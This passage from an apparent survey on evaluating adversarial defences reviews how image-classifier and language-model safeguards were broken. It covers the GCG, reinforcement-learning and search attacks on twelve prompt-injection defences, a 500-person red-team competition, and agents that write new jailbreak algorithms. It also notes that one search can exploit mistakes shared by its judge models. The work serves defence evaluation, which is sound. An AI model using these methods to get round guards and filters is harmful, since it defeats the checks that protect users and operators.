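Another common fault was to search for inputs that raise a score that does not measure the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a score consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent score, even a perfect search can end on an input that fails. The adaptive attack on SENTINEL, which did not try to change the harmfulness score, may have had this fault.

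Some designers used a checklist instead of a tailored attack. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients listed five warning signs, such as black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones, and later papers treated the absence of all five as evidence of real robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a classifier and shows none of the five signs.

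They tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. Under a standard gradient attack, the classifier had 50.9% accuracy without noise and 60.6% with one version of the defence. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the defence's accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below the 50.9% measured without noise. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that this may not catch every case.

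### Twelve defences and 500 people

Language-model defences repeated much of this history. Nasr and colleagues, whose study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, chose twelve of them: three that change the prompt, three that train the model, four guard models and two that rely on a secret. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method. They ran the loop in four ways:

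- The gradient attack was GCG.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results. For each example, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search keeps a pool of promising injections. One language model rewrites them, another rates each result from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.
- Human red-teaming relies on people. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

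For each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work. This is enough to show that a defence fails, but not to rank the twelve defences. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, whose fixed plans would have guaranteed that the attack failed in most of the chosen tasks. A useful test of those designs needs tasks in which outside data can affect what the agent does.

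In a comparison on 29 scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. However, many people attempted each scenario independently, while the search had one run, and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison therefore shows that every scenario was breakable and that a single automated run missed almost a third of them, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

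The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. For one Gemini model, 12.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 32.5% succeeded with Protect AI's detector. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. Participants differed in skill, some sent the same text repeatedly, and those who had solved one version may have reused their injections on the other.

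People may since have lost some of their advantage. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this is a static test that replays attacks people wrote against other models, so the low rate does not show how often the same people could succeed with new attacks.

### AI agents that write attacks

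Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single method would have worked on all thirteen defences. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* repeated the advice to design these attacks by hand. That conclusion was reasonable for fixed algorithms, but AI agents can now read a defence's paper and code and write an attack for it, which is much closer to what those researchers did.

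*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break defences for image classifiers. An agent receives the defence's paper and code, and has to produce images that the defended classifier gets wrong. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions but only 37% of the real ones, so results on clean exercises can greatly overstate how well an agent will do on messy code. The models tested are now well over a year old, so both figures are probably too low for current models.

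*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that invent attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. An agent starts with 33 published methods and their results, writes a variation, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, and repeats. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard model with public parameters, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against the largest version of Meta SecAlign, another new algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best older method after careful tuning.

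The agents had developed that second algorithm on three unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output strings of random tokens. It was therefore a better general attack, not one tailored to Meta SecAlign. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published ideas, and agents without the collection of earlier methods did far worse. *Claudini* nevertheless proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. That seems right where the designer can run the model privately, since the agents need only computing time and existing code.

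*AutoRISE* (2026) lets an agent rewrite a whole program for generating jailbreaks, and keeps an edit if it improves the score from three judge models. The agent can change the program's strategy as well as its settings, but the search will also favor edits that exploit any mistake the judges share.

Attacking agents can reuse what they learn from one target against the next. Kurakin and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Argon an empty list of strategies and had it attack Gemini 3.8 Flash. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when each success could add a strategy for later scenarios. An evaluation that resets the attacker for every scenario will therefore underestimate one who reuses successful strategies.

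### How strong an attacker to assume

Carlini and colleagues defend white-box tests on the grounds that a defence which survives a white-box attack will also survive a black-box one, whereas the reverse doesn't follow. Some designers object that these tests are too strict, and a company with a private guard model can fairly say that outsiders will probably never see its parameters. Carlini and colleagues also consider it unfair to call a defence's claim broken when an attack uses larger changes than the defence claims to withstand, though such an attack may show that the defence has limited practical value.

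The dispute is partly about what counts as white-box. *AutoDojo* applies that label to Nasr and colleagues' attacker, which it describes as having full knowledge of each defence, but most of their attacks relied on outputs, scores or a description of the method and did not need the parameters. The clearest way to settle such arguments is to report separate results for an attacker who sees only the replies, one who also knows the design, and one with full access. The differences between those results measure how much secrecy contributes, as the two results for MELON showed.

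People raise a similar objection to unlimited attack budgets. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. But their attacks did not need an especially large budget. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries, and the median first success came after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

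The objection is stronger for a service that can count attempts. If the homework helper suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, the left end of the success curve, where attempts are few, is a better guide to its risk than the right end. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the related view that several imperfect layers of defence may make harm rare enough in practice. An operator who relies on a limit on attempts should report it alongside the curve and test whether attackers can get round it.

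A failed attack is evidence that a defence works if the attack was strong, but it isn't proof. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". An evaluator can check the attack's strength. The attack should work when the defence is switched off and on similar defences that others have already broken. Its success rate should also rise towards 100% as the evaluator relaxes the limits on the attacker. If it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed.

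Outsiders' attempts to influence a component are stronger evidence than the designer's own, so publishing usable code matters. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine ICLR 2018 defences they examined as they spent attacking them.

### What a certificate covers

A mathematical proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do, but only under its stated conditions. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs for image classifiers usually guarantee that no change smaller than ε will alter the label of any image in a particular set. The guarantee does not extend to new images that users submit. Proofs also tend to require specially built classifiers, and in 2019 the best defences without proofs often appeared far more robust in experiments than the certified ones.

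An attacker can also defeat a certified classifier without invalidating its proof, by going outside the proof's conditions. The 2021 survey cites the Shadow Attack, which did this with changes larger than the certified distance but still hard for people to notice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence of this kind provides provable guarantees, is robust in practice and scales to large systems all at once.

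Guarantees for language-model pipelines depend on conditions that are even easier to overlook. The SmoothLLM and MELON guarantees depend on quantities that the attacker controls. The FIDES guarantee is more useful because it depends on correct labels, which the operator controls. An evaluator can treat each condition as another component and ask which of the four kinds of influence an attacker has over it.

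The homework helper could have a useful guarantee of this kind. If the company gives the main model no tool for sending messages and no access to other students' records, no prompt can make it email a stranger or reveal a classmate's marks, regardless of what the paraphraser produces or the guard misses. The company can't get the same guarantee about what the model writes, so it would still need to test whether the model gives students dangerous advice.
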